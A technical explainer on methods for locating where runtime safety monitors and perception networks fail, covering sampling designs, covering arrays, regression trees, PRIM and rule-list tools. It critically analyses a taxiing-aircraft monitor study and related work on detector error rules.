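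A fixed sequence gives no estimate of its own error. Owen therefore suggests using ten independently scrambled copies of a Sobol sample by default and estimating the error from the spread of their averages. He tested this on five standard engineering formulas with 1,024 points per copy. Compared with the same number of random draws, the method reduced the variance by a factor of about 2 million for an electrical circuit, but only 3.4 for a robot arm.

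A monitor's results will probably be closer to the robot arm's, or worse, because they jump between miss and warning and vary between repetitions, while the largest gains need smooth functions. The classical error bound for these sequences also generally fails for a yes-or-no result, unless the edges of the "yes" region run parallel to the axes. The region "after 14:00 with more than 60% cloud" has such edges, but a region where the sun is too low for the amount of cloud has a slanted one. Scrambled points still work in that case, and their advantage over random draws grows with the sample size, though how fast is hard to predict.

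### Covering arrays

A covering array guarantees that every combination of values of any t parameters occurs in at least one test. The number t is the strength of the array, and an array of strength two is called pairwise. Five tests are enough to cover every pair of values of four two-valued parameters, which have 16 combinations in all:

| Test | Time | Cloud | Skid marks | Starting side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
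| 1 | morning | clear | no | left |
| 2 | morning | heavy | yes | right |
| 3 | afternoon | clear | yes | right |
| 4 | afternoon | heavy | no | right |
| 5 | afternoon | heavy | yes | left |

Tests 4 and 5 include heavy cloud in the afternoon. But the table contains only 20 of the 32 combinations of three values, and it is missing a clear afternoon without skid marks.

A common algorithm builds the array one parameter at a time. It starts with every combination of values for the first t parameters. For each remaining parameter, it gives each row the value that covers the most new combinations, then adds rows for any combinations still missing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2008) publishes ready-made arrays from a version of this algorithm.

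The savings grow quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with four values each have 1,048,576 combinations, but *Covering and Radius-covering Arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2019) lists a pairwise array for them with only 24 tests. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) established that seven such parameters already need 21 tests, so ten need at least that many. The table below gives the smallest arrays that Colbourn and colleagues list for each strength, with the simulated time at 200 seconds per run.

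| Every combination of | Tests | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 parameters | 24 | 1.3 hours |
| 3 parameters | 112 | 6 hours |
| 4 parameters | 508 | 28 hours |
| 5 parameters | 2,044 | 114 hours |
| 6 parameters | 11,197 | 26 days |
| all 10 parameters | 1,048,576 | 6.6 years |

The number of values per parameter affects the number of pairwise tests more than the number of parameters does. Four parameters with ten values each need at least 100 tests, because any two parameters have 100 combinations of values.

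Covering arrays suit faults that appear every time their trigger is present, and a monitor's failures are rarely that consistent. In the running example, the monitor has a 40% miss rate on cloudy afternoons. If danger arises in half of those runs, a single test has only a 20% chance of showing a miss, but the array would still count the combination as covered. Engineers also have to divide continuous parameters into classes and assume that one value represents its whole class, which can hide a failure just as a grid can. A covering array is a quick way to check that no listed combination has been forgotten, but one or two runs per combination are far too few to estimate a miss rate.

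### How many parameters interact in a failure

The case for small arrays is based on studies of faults in conventional software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to be true at the same time to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when it is on high power and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two.

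An analysis of 329 error reports from a large NASA data system found that one condition was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, two or fewer were enough for 93%, and three or fewer for 98%. In an earlier study of 342 medical device recalls, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions involved, and testing all pairs of conditions could have revealed 97% of those flaws. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures. No failure in any of these systems needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors for very strong assurance, though it notes that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

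Even for software, the evidence is limited to failures that somebody noticed and could explain, and a failure that needs seven conditions is less likely to be among them. Results also varied within the planning software of a single NASA spacecraft, where pairwise tests found more than 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of those in the engine and interface. Kuhn and colleagues caution that the approach may work less well for real-time software and for failures that depend on a sequence of events. A taxiing aircraft has both features, because each steering correction changes the next image.

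Several papers apply the idea to machine learning by treating the features of the data as the parameters. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) measures the share of valid t-way combinations that appear in a data set. A variant measures the combinations that occur in one data set but not another, for example in operation but not in training. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses this variant to choose which data to label, and cites an earlier result that a data set with greater coverage produced a better model. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) uses coverage to predict classification errors, and acknowledges that other researchers have criticised its use in deep learning.

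This work suggests that missing combinations can help predict where a model will do badly, but it doesn't show that a few conditions are enough to explain a model's failures. There is good reason to doubt that they always are, because a neural network adds up many small influences, and its failures may depend on many conditions at once. A mistake in a branch written by a programmer needs only the two or three variables in that branch to have certain values.

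Suppose each of ten parameters adds between 0 and 3 points of difficulty, and a monitor fails when the total reaches 24. About 7,300 of the 1,048,576 combinations then cause a failure, but eight parameters must be at their worst values to guarantee one regardless of the other two. Although a strength-six array would not be designed to find such failures, it would probably include many of them because it has 11,197 tests.

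The software finding is therefore only a working assumption for a trained monitor. Engineers can test it by checking whether rules with two or three conditions account for most of the misses in a random sample.

### Sampling evenly or by exposure

All these designs except the covering array also require choosing how often each value should occur. Sampling evenly gives all parts of a range equal weight, while sampling by exposure matches how often values occur in real operation. For a Latin hypercube, sampling by exposure means dividing each range into bands of equal probability instead of equal width, as McKay and colleagues did. If half of all flights leave before 10:00, half of the bands cover times before 10:00.

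Exposure sampling makes the plain average of the scores an estimate of real performance, but it yields little data on rare conditions. In the running example, cloudy afternoons account for 4% of dangerous cases in operation. If they account for 16% in an even sample, 1,000 dangerous cases would give these results:

| | By exposure | Evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on cloudy afternoons | 40 | 160 |
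| Standard error of the miss rate there | 7.7 points | 3.9 points |
| Standard error of the overall miss rate | 0.37 points | 0.26 points |

The even sample's plain average miss rate would be 6.7%, but the true rate is 2%. To correct this, engineers weight the miss rate in each part of the space by that part's exposure and add up the results. For a cloudier airport, they only need to change the weights, as long as the miss rate within each part stays the same.

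Even sampling gives the better overall estimate here only because it happens to put more cases where the monitor is unreliable. If the misses were concentrated in ordinary conditions, exposure sampling would do better. Whether sampling is even also depends on how engineers measure the condition. For fog with visibility between 100 metres and 10 kilometres, sampling visibility evenly puts 1% of scenarios below 200 metres, while sampling fog density evenly puts about half of them there, if density is proportional to one divided by visibility.

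Engineers can also set the share of a rare condition directly. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) tests a taxiing aircraft whose network was trained only on clear mornings, and gives each run a one-in-three chance of unusual weather. These runs provide plenty of data on unfamiliar conditions, but their average needs the same weighting.

The choice of sample also affects which rules the data can support. In the exposure sample above, the monitor misses about 16 dangers on cloudy afternoons, too few to tell whether the aircraft's starting position also matters. The even sample has about 64 such misses. But it also contains more cases from conditions that rarely occur, and a method that treats all rows equally may use its rules to describe those conditions. Engineers who want rules about real operation can keep the even sample and weight each row by its exposure.

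## Extracting failure rules with regression trees

Once every scenario has a score, engineers commonly use a regression tree to get a short description of the scenarios where the monitor did badly. The tree divides the scenarios by yes-or-no questions about their parameters, such as "is the fog high?", and predicts the average score in each final group, called a leaf. The answers that lead to a low-scoring leaf form a rule that a developer or pilot can read.

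### Choosing the questions

The algorithm judges a group of scenarios by its squared error, which is the squared difference between each score and the group's average, added up over the group. It is zero when all the scores are equal. To build a tree, the algorithm:

1. lists every way to split the scenarios in two by a single parameter,
2. adds up the squared errors of the two resulting groups for each split,
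3. keeps the split with the lowest total,
4. repeats the search inside each group until a stopping rule applies.

For a numeric variable such as the starting offset, the regression tree algorithm tries a cut between every two neighbouring values, so 1,996 different offsets allow 1,995 cuts. For a categorical variable, it tries every way to divide the values into two groups, so four levels of cloud allow seven divisions.

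Suppose engineers test a monitor in eight scenarios, two for each combination of fog and time, and record these miss rates:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Low fog | 2%, 2% | 2%, 2% |
| High fog | 4%, 4% | 20%, 24% |

The average is 7.5%, and the squared error around it is 574. There are two possible first splits:

| First split | Group averages | Squared error left | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
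| Fog | 2% (low), 13% (high) | 0 + 332 = 332 | 242 |
| Time | 3% (day), 12% (night) | 4 + 408 = 412 | 162 |

Fog removes more, so it comes first. The low-fog scenarios all have the same miss rate and need no further split. Splitting the high-fog scenarios by time lowers their squared error from 332 to 8, which gives this tree:

```
Is the fog high?
  no  -> 2%
  yes -> Is it night?
           no  -> 4%
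           yes -> 22%
```

The path to the last leaf gives the rule "high fog at night", with an error rate of 22%. With an error limit of 10%, only this leaf can be a failure region, and it must also meet the minimum exposure. A longer path may contain two conditions on the same parameter. For example, "cloud above 40%" followed by "cloud above 60%" means "cloud above 60%".

The 22% is an unweighted average of two scenarios. Weighting each scenario by its number of dangers gives every leaf the pooled miss rate instead.

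Each question in the tree tests one parameter, so on numerical parameters every rule describes a box with edges parallel to the axes. If a failure region has a slanted edge, such as "the sun is too low for this amount of cloud", the tree approximates the edge in steps, using several rules that are each based on fewer scenarios.

### Why small regions come late

The squared error that a split removes is also equal to

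(n₁ × n₂ / n) × (difference between the group averages)²

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and n is their sum. For fog this gives (4 × 4 / 8) × 11² = 242. For a given difference, the result is largest when the groups are the same size, which puts small failure regions at a disadvantage.

Suppose the miss rate is 40 percentage points higher in 1% of the scenarios than in the rest. Separating that 1% reduces the mean squared error by 0.01 × 0.99 × 40², or 15.8. Splitting the table into halves that differ by 8 points reduces it by 0.5 × 0.5 × 8², or 16. The algorithm therefore splits the table in half first, although engineers would much rather know about the 1%. It may still find the small region further down the tree. Sampling a suspect condition more heavily makes this more likely, because the condition then fills more of the table.

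### When to stop splitting

Without a stopping rule, the algorithm keeps adding questions until the tree also fits chance differences. If each of the eight scenarios also had its own starting offset, one more question about the offset could separate the 20% from the 24%. R², the share of the variation in scores that the tree explains, would rise from 0.986 to 1, even if the offset had no effect.

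Engineers usually limit the tree's depth, the number of questions on a path, or set a minimum number of scenarios per leaf. A depth of two allows rules with at most two conditions. In a table of 1,996 scenarios, a minimum of 20 per leaf prevents leaves based on a handful of runs, but the tree then can't isolate a failure region that makes up less than 1% of the table.

Stopping as soon as a split removes little error is riskier, because a poor split can lead to a good one. In the fog example, the second split reduces the error by 324, more than the first does. The usual alternative is pruning, in which the algorithm grows a large tree and then cuts back the branches that don't improve its predictions.

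Cross-validation tests those predictions on scenarios that were not used to fit the tree. In the fog example, engineers could leave out one scenario at a time, fit a tree to the other seven and predict the missing score. These trees would predict 24% for the scenario that scored 20%, 20% for the one that scored 24%, and the correct score for the other six. The squared errors add up to 32, so R² on held-out scenarios is 0.944, compared with 0.986 on the data used to fit the original tree. Ten-fold cross-validation leaves out a tenth of the scenarios at a time instead. Engineers repeat it for several depths and leaf sizes and keep the settings with the lowest error.

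This shows that the tree predicts well overall, but not that a particular rule is real. That depends on how uncertain the leaf's average is and whether the rule still appears when the data changes slightly.

### Conditions that matter only together

The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each step without considering what the split makes possible later. It can therefore overlook two parameters that matter only in combination. Suppose an aircraft taxis north, so that the sun is on its right in the morning and on its left in the afternoon, and the monitor misses many more dangers when the aircraft starts on the sunny side of the centreline:

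| | Starts left | Starts right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Afternoon | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| Average | 11% | 11% | 11% |

With two scenarios in each cell, the squared error is 648. Splitting on either time or starting side alone leaves two groups that both average 11%, so neither split reduces the error. Splitting on one and then the other would reduce it to zero. An algorithm that requires every split to reduce the error stops before the first one and predicts an 11% miss rate everywhere.

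In real data, every parameter shows a small difference by chance, and the algorithm splits first on the parameter with the largest difference. If ten parameters look equally useless on their own and only two of them matter, the first split has a one in five chance of using a parameter that matters. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the data on an irrelevant parameter, and the same problem recurs in each half, with half as many scenarios.

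Engineers who suspect such a combination can add it to the table as a yes-or-no column, here "starts on the sunny side". The first split then removes the full 648. Ten parameters have 45 pairs, so engineers could add a column for every pair, but each new column makes a chance finding more likely. The algorithm could also look two steps ahead. With about 4,000 possible splits at each step, it would then have to try some 16 million combinations instead of 4,000 splits.

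Exact cancellation like this is probably uncommon. A failure region in one corner of the space raises the average miss rate for each of its conditions, so each parameter that defines the region has some effect on its own, but that effect shrinks quickly as the number of conditions grows. Suppose scenarios are sampled evenly and the monitor fails only in the last fifth of the day under the top fifth of cloud cover. The best first split then explains one sixth of the variation in miss rate between scenarios, and the second explains the rest. If the region also requires the last fifth of a third parameter's range, the first split explains only about 3%, and with a fourth parameter 0.6%. Random variation between runs can easily hide an effect that small.

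### The taxiing monitor and its rivals

Sharifi and colleagues used a regression tree to relate the taxiing monitor's scores in their 1,996 scenarios to the time of day, the cloud cover, and the aircraft's starting offset and heading. The aircraft used TinyTaxiNet, an open-source substitute for a larger Boeing network that the researchers could not obtain. TinyTaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to that line.

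The researchers compared four forecasting models as monitors. Each received nine seconds of history and forecast the next three. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), MQCNN and Seq2Seq forecast all three seconds at once. The fourth, DeepAR, forecasts one second and uses the result to forecast the next, so its errors can accumulate. It also receives only the aircraft's past distances and the scenario, not the network's estimates.

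The researchers trained each model 30 times. These are the average results when the monitor warns according to the 99.5th percentile of its forecast, the most cautious one they tested:

| Model | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 17 | 4,026 | 0.924 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| MQCNN | 1,038 | 2,225 | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Seq2Seq | 1,670 | 1,643 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
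| DeepAR | 10 | 19,859 | 0.712 | 1.000 | 0.961 |

TFT clearly had the best balance. Seq2Seq missed about 160 times as many dangers as DeepAR but scored slightly higher, because DeepAR raised twelve times as many false alarms. Sharifi and colleagues point out that differences of 1–2% in F3 correspond to hundredfold differences in misses. A tree fitted to F3 has the same weakness, since two regions can have nearly equal scores and very different numbers of misses.

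### Thirty-one laps of driving

The study's second data set is much smaller. It comes from an earlier experiment in which the DAVE-2 network steered a car around one track in the Udacity simulator. The car drove one lap in clear weather and ten each in fog, rain and snow, with the intensity rising in steps of 10%. The scenario parameters are the type of weather, its intensity and the car's starting offset, which is the car's recorded position when an episode began.

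When the car left the track, the simulator put it back at the next waypoint, which interrupted the recording. Sharifi and colleagues cut the laps at these points, discarded pieces shorter than 15 seconds and divided the long ones. This left 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds, or about 0.8% as much data as for the aircraft. That was too little data to give the monitors nine seconds of history, so they received only three seconds.

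TFT again did best at the 99.5th percentile, with a recall of 0.985, a precision of 0.605 and an F3 of 0.927. On average, it missed about two of roughly 150 dangerous windows and raised 97 false alarms. The researchers also think the lower scores suggest that a good monitor needs to learn from many varied violations.

They did not fit a tree to this data, which could hardly have supported one. A leaf for snow above 70% intensity would contain only three laps. Cutting the laps into episodes would give more rows, but episodes from the same lap share the same weather, so they are not independent tests of its effect. No lap combines two types of weather, so a tree could not find a failure that requires both fog and rain. Position on the track is not a parameter, so no rule could describe a failure at one particular bend.

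Discarding the short pieces may also have removed important evidence. A piece is short when the car leaves the track soon after the simulator has put it back, which presumably happens most often in the worst weather. A failure region in those conditions could have lost much of its data before the search for failure regions began.

### Three rules for the aircraft

For the aircraft, Sharifi and colleagues fitted a tree to the F3 score of the TFT monitor in each scenario, again at the 99.5th percentile. They tried combinations of maximum depth and minimum leaf size and kept the tree with the lowest average error in ten-fold cross-validation. Its mean squared error was 3 × 10⁻⁴, so its prediction for a scenario was typically off by about 0.017. Its R² was 0.68. They report three rules for the part of the scenario space with the lowest scores:

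| Conditions | F3 |
|---|---|
| Afternoon, moderate or high cloud | 0.952 |
| Afternoon, no cloud or low cloud | 0.973 |
| Morning, starting heading between −10° and −7.5° | 0.984 |

An R² of 0.68 is high for a model that uses only four parameters, since some of the variation between runs is random. It may be slightly optimistic, because the article does not specify whether it comes from held-out scenarios. The model also leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, gives one likely reason. Neural networks can give very different outputs for similar inputs, so a region of the scenario space can contain both safe and unsafe scenarios, and a leaf's average can hide a few that are much worse.

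The first two rules cover all afternoons, and cloud makes the score worse. The third is weaker, because 0.984 is close to the monitor's overall score of 0.992. It also applies to only one side, as the tree's worst rules include no matching one for headings between 7.5° and 10° the other way. The position of the sun, the view of the runway or chance could cause this asymmetry. The article does not report how many scenarios each rule is based on, which a reader would need to know to judge whether chance is a likely explanation.

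Sharifi and colleagues present the tree as an example of what is feasible. They added it and the driving data after releasing the first version of the study in May 2024. The journal article followed in January 2025.

### False alarms rather than misses

The natural reading of the first rule is that the monitor misses more dangers on cloudy afternoons. The published counts point to false alarms instead. Since one miss weighs as much as nine false alarms in F3, the counts show how much each lowers the score. This is the breakdown for TFT, with the last column calculated from the published averages:

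| Forecast percentile | Misses | False alarms | F3 | Share of the lost score due to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 729 | 348 | 0.986 | 95% |
| 95th | 131 | 1,677 | 0.994 | 41% |
| 97.5th | 78 | 2,190 | 0.994 | 24% |
| 99.5th | 17 | 4,026 | 0.992 | 4% |

The monitor's F3 of 0.952 on cloudy afternoons is far more likely to reflect false alarms than misses. At the 99.5th percentile, which the tree used, misses account for only 4% of the lost score. If the monitor had raised no false alarms on cloudy afternoons, that F3 would mean it missed 5.3% of the dangerous windows there. Even if the region held only a tenth of the study's roughly 49,000 dangerous windows, that would be about 260 misses, but the monitor made 17 in the whole test. If it had missed nothing there, the same score would mean a precision of 66%, so one warning in three would be needless. These calculations are approximate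 because the tree averages scores over runs, which gives more weight to a miss in a run with little danger.

The 40% miss rate on cloudy afternoons in the running example is invented, and the real monitor came nowhere near it.

Sharifi and colleagues suggest that users be vigilant in the low-scoring conditions and intervene when necessary, which is sensible if the monitor misses dangers. If it warns too often, the more likely consequences are emergency stops, a switch away from autonomous taxiing, and delayed flights, all of which the researchers list as effects of false alarms. A pilot who has learned that one warning in three is needless may also start ignoring the warnings.

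To find where the monitor misses dangers, engineers could fit a second tree to the miss rate at the 50th percentile, where there are 729 misses. The tree's rules would apply to a less cautious monitor, but they might show where the forecasts themselves tend to be too optimistic.

### Low scores where danger is rare

A low F3 can also come from the scenario, since precision falls when fewer windows are dangerous. Suppose a monitor catches every danger and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe windows. In runs with 20 dangerous windows out of 40, it raises one false alarm on average and scores about 0.995. In runs with only 5 dangerous windows, it scores about 0.966. The monitor is equally good in both, but its scores differ by nearly as much as those of the study's first and third rules.

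Sharifi and colleagues saw this effect when they tested a second requirement, that the aircraft's heading stay within 5° of the centreline's direction. TFT raised 4,809 false alarms for heading, not many more than the 4,026 for distance. But heading violations were much rarer, with about 2,300 dangerous windows, and precision was 0.308, compared with 0.924 for distance. The F3 score for heading was 0.774, and would have been only about 0.83 even if TFT had missed no dangerous windows. The researchers also attribute the lower precision to the smaller share of violations.

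Cloudy afternoons might therefore score low partly because the aircraft spends less time outside its limit then, which would reveal little about the monitor. Fitting one tree to the miss rate and another to the false alarms per safe window would separate the monitor's performance from the aircraft's, because neither rate depends directly on how common danger is.

### Runs without a violation

In 48% of runs, the test part contained no violation, so even one false alarm makes the count form of F3 zero. The article does not state how the researchers scored these runs. It refers readers to a replication package for preprocessing details, and the package is worth checking before relying on the rules.

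No scenario in the tree's data can have scored zero. The published mean squared error of 3 × 10⁻⁴ over 1,996 scenarios gives a total squared error of about 0.6. The tree's lowest prediction is 0.952, so a single scenario with a score of zero would have a squared error of at least 0.9.

There were some 4,000 false alarms in total, so at least one very likely occurred in the roughly 960 runs without a violation. The researchers therefore probably left these runs out or gave them some other score. If they left them out, the first rule means that F3 averages 0.952 on cloudy afternoons with a violation. The rule would then not cover false alarms on afternoons when the aircraft stays on course, where they are most clearly a nuisance.

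Giving every violation-free run a score of 1 instead would make regions with few violations look good regardless of how often the monitor warned there. The choice of score affects almost half of the scenarios and could change which regions have the lowest scores.

### Where the rules apply

The scores come only from the last 40 seconds or so of each run, so the rules don't describe how the monitor performs while the aircraft gets under way. This makes the third rule harder to interpret, because it links the starting heading to the monitor's performance more than two and a half minutes later. The effect could be indirect. An aircraft that starts at a steep angle may be more likely to follow the imaginary line that the network often mistook for the centreline, and could still be following it at the end of the run.

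The monitor had also trained on the earlier part of the same runs. Splitting data by time is standard in forecasting because it keeps a model from learning from the future. But here the exact starting position and heading could identify an individual run, so the monitor may have learned how particular runs tend to develop. Cross-validating the tree does not solve this problem, because it holds scenarios out from the tree but not from the monitor. In new scenarios, the low scores could be lower or occur under different conditions.

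To check, engineers would divide the scenarios into, say, ten groups and train the monitor ten times, completely leaving out a different group each time. They would score each trained monitor on the group left out and fit the tree to those scores. Training takes far longer than fitting the tree. The study's experiments took more than 7,500 GPU hours over 42 days, while fitting a tree to 2,000 rows takes seconds.

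The weather stayed constant during each run, so the rule's "moderate or high cloud" category does not cover sudden jumps in image brightness when the sun comes out from behind a cloud. These jumps could be harder for both the network and the monitor. The categories are also broad. "Afternoon" includes both early afternoon and the last hour before sunset, so the rule cannot show whether low sun is the cause.

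Sharifi and colleagues hope developers will use such rules to generate more scenarios in the weak regions and retrain the monitor on them, but they left testing this to future work. A fair test would retrain one copy of the monitor on additional cloudy-afternoon scenarios and another on the same number of scenarios from the whole space, then compare their misses and false alarms in scenarios that neither has seen. Without the second copy, any improvement might come simply from more data.

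## Other ways to describe where a monitor fails

A regression tree needs a score and a full set of parameter values for every scenario, and it tends to split off large groups before small ones. Other methods accept right-or-wrong results, search for small regions directly, or work on camera images for which nobody recorded the conditions. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on monitored components, such as object detectors, and not on monitors.

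| Method | What it needs | How it forms a region | What the engineer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification tree | Parameters, right or wrong | Splits all scenarios step by step | Boxes |
| Anchor | Parameters, right or wrong | Adds conditions around one failure | A box around an example |
| Box peeling | Parameters, a score | Trims the edges of one large box | One box at a time |
| Rule list | Parameters, right or wrong | Takes the best rule, removes its cases, repeats | Short rules joined by "or" |
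| Fuzzy rules | Parameters, right or wrong | Groups cases around typical examples | Examples with a degree of similarity |
| Failure clustering | Failure images | Groups similar images | Sets of images to interpret |
| Clustering plus simulator | Failure images, a simulator | Recreates each cluster in simulation | Parameter ranges |
| Slice discovery | All images, right or wrong | Groups similar images and ranks the groups by error rate | Sets of images, sometimes with a caption |

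### Trees and anchors on detector errors

In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) studied a monitored component, the network SqueezeDet, which finds cars in images. They wrote four traffic scenes as Scenic programs and rendered them in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. For each scene, they used 950 images to find rules and another 950 to test those rules. They counted the detector as correct on an image if its F1 score exceeded 0.8.

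Their first method was a classification tree. It works like a regression tree, but each leaf predicts a category, here "correct" or "incorrect".

The second method, anchors, starts from a single image. Suppose the detector failed on a nearby red van at 7:00 in the rain. The algorithm fixes one of these conditions, such as "nearby", varies the others and checks how often the detector still fails. It fixes more conditions until the detector fails on nearly all variations. Rendering every variation would take too long, so Kim and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the detector's result from the scene parameters and ran the variations through the forest. The resulting rule therefore describes when the forest predicts a failure, which may differ from when the detector fails.

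They therefore added each failure rule to its Scenic program, generated 500 new images and counted the real failures. These were the best rules:

| Scene | Conditions | Failure rate without rule | With rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crossing a traffic island | Car within 8.84 m, in one part of the island, of one model | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hiding another | After 7:30, any weather except "neutral", first car within 11.3 m | 27.7% | 44.9% |
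| Three cars merging in front of a low sun | Before 8:00, "neutral" weather, limits on one car's heading and another's colour | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| One car cutting in, another over the centre line | Three particular car models, limits on two cars' colours | 10.4% | 57.3% |

Anchors found the best rule in every scene except the second. In that scene, the game sometimes placed pedestrians near the camera, and the detector mistook them for cars. The game did not record these pedestrians, so no rule could include them.

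The first rule is useful because it identifies a surprising weakness in the detector, which did worse on nearby cars. The fourth is almost useless in practice. If the program draws each car's model evenly from the 14 available and its colours evenly from the full range, only about one scene in 180,000 meets all the conditions. A tree would probably never find such a region in 950 images, but an anchor can because it starts from an image inside the region. The rule describes a real weakness, since failures were more than five times as common in the new images, but the region is too rare to meet any sensible minimum exposure. The paper reports that this rule covers 87% of the original parameter space. That cannot be its share of the scenes, because a 57.3% failure rate in 87% of them would make the overall rate at least 50%, not 10.4%.

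On the original test images, the failure rules also had very low recall, in some cases zero. They identified conditions in which the detector usually fails, but most of its failures happened outside those conditions.

Kim and colleagues also used the detector's internal activations to refine the labels, which helped with rules for success but mostly not with rules for failure. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that writes rules in terms of neuron values. For a network that reads handwritten digits, one rule for mistakes set seven limits on neuron values and reached 80% precision and 30% recall on test images. A program can check such a rule during operation, but an engineer can't learn from it which conditions to avoid.

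### Peeling a box around the worst scenarios

The patient rule induction method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999, searches for one small region with a high average instead of dividing up the whole space:

1. Start with a box that contains every scenario.
2. For each numerical parameter, try cutting off the 5% of scenarios in the box with the lowest values, and the 5% with the highest. For each category, try removing one value.
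3. Make the cut that leaves the highest average error in the box.
4. Repeat until the box holds only a chosen minimum share of the scenarios.
5. Move the edges outwards again wherever this raises the average.
6. To find another region, set aside the scenarios in the box and start again.

Suppose again that a monitor misses 40% of dangers in the last fifth of the day when cloud cover is in the top fifth of its range, and 0.4% otherwise. In an even sample, the miss rate is 1.98%. Cutting the earliest 5% of the day raises it to 2.07%, while cutting the cloudiest 5% lowers it to 1.65%. PRIM therefore trims early hours and clear skies. After 62 cuts, 31 for each parameter, the box holds 4.2% of the scenarios and has a miss rate of 38.5%.

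An engineer with an error limit of 10% can stop earlier, after 36 cuts, when the box holds 16% of the scenarios. PRIM produces the whole series of boxes, so the engineer can see how the miss rate rises as the box shrinks and choose one that suits the error limit and minimum exposure.

Each cut is small, so a mistaken one removes few scenarios. Seven even splits by a tree reduce 2,000 scenarios to groups of about 16, whereas 62 cuts of 5% still leave 83. But the early cuts depend on tiny differences. In the example, a useful first cut raises the average by only 0.09 percentage points, and random variation can easily make a cut on an irrelevant parameter look better. PRIM always looks for the highest average, so it will return a box that looks like a failure region even when the data contain none. Engineers should measure the miss rate in the box on scenarios that the search did not use.

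### Lists of short rules

Several tools find conditions under which a classifier of tabular data makes mistakes, so they too examine the component. *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (2023) uses the term "attention set" for the cases that meet such conditions. A person can then inspect these cases.

*Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions* (Eberlein, Cito and Grunske, 2025) presents MMDFAST, which marks each prediction as right or wrong and trains a random forest to predict the mistakes. It uses the forest to pick the three most informative features, then fits a decision tree to them with at most two splits per path. It turns the path with the best balance of precision and recall into a rule, removes the cases that the rule covers, and fits a new tree to the rest. By default, it stops once the rules cover 60%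 of the mistakes.

One classifier in the study predicts whether changes by different programmers to a Python project will conflict. MMDFAST found that it tends to be wrong under these conditions:

(files changed in parallel > 0 and commits > 1) or lines added > 23

The rule had a precision of 34% and a recall of 62%. In other words, the classifier is wrong in 34% of the cases that the rule covers, and those cases contain 62% of its mistakes. A rule's precision is therefore the error rate in its region, the quantity that engineers compare with the error limit τ. The region's size follows from the same figures:

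share of cases in the region = recall × overall error rate / precision

Eberlein and colleagues say good models for this task are about 95% accurate. With a 5% error rate, the rule would cover about 9% of cases, and errors would be nearly seven times as common in those cases as they are overall.

An earlier tool, MMD, from *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction* (2021), builds its rules from all the features. On 11 datasets, ranging from 300 heart patients to about 50,000 code merges, MMDFAST took between 0.4 and 12.4 seconds, compared with 54 seconds to 38 minutes for MMD. MMDFAST's F1 score on held-out data was significantly higher on ten of the datasets, but its precision was only between 20% and 58%.

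Some of these rules may describe little more than the typical case. For hotel bookings, one rule covers those made between 8 and 228 days ahead, with a precision of 20% and a recall of 85%. If 80% of all bookings fall in that range, the classifier's overall error rate is 19%, so it is barely more likely to be wrong about the bookings the rule covers than about bookings in general. Engineers should therefore compare a rule's precision with the overall error rate.

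Another tool, from *Leveraging Feature Bias for Scalable Misprediction Explanation of Machine Learning Models*, concentrates on feature values that are rare in the data, because models often do badly there. This cuts diagnosis time by 92%, but the tool could miss a monitor's failures in common conditions.

### Regions without sharp edges

Under a rule such as "cloud above 60%", a sky with 61% cloud belongs to the region and one with 59% does not. Fuzzy rules replace this edge with a gradual one. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, each region has a typical set of conditions p at its centre, and any other conditions o belong to it to the degree

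μ(o) = 1 / (1 + distance(o, p)² / σ²)

where σ reflects how widely the region's cases are spread. Membership is 1 at the centre, 0.5 at a distance of σ and 0.1 at 3σ.

The monitored component was YOLOv5, an object detector, running on real road images. The images had labels for weather, scene and time of day, plus measurements such as brightness and contrast. The method learned ten regions from 6,127 images and marked two as unreliable. One centres on a dark city street on a clear night, the other on an overcast city street by day.

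An engineer can look at a typical image from each region, which is easier to understand than a list of thresholds. The region's boundaries are less clear. The researchers' operating specification excludes the overcast region at a brightness of 111.2, a contrast of 3.284 and a clearness of 0.48, without defining how far from these values the exclusion extends. Membership in a fuzzy region never falls to zero, so the region has no definite size or error rate until someone chooses a cut-off.

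The researchers also used the rules as a monitor that warns of likely detector errors. For comparison, they trained a decision tree on the same data. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 4% | 3% |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 47% | 40% |

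The fuzzy monitor had the lowest safety gain of the five monitors tested, one of which warned at random, contrary to the abstract's claim that it increases safety more than other monitors do. Its advantage is that it seldom interrupts the system. Both monitors in the table were only slightly better than rejecting the same number of images at random. A second test covered errors that could cause a collision with a stopped car. The published rates correspond to about 13 such errors, of which the fuzzy monitor caught none and the decision tree caught three.

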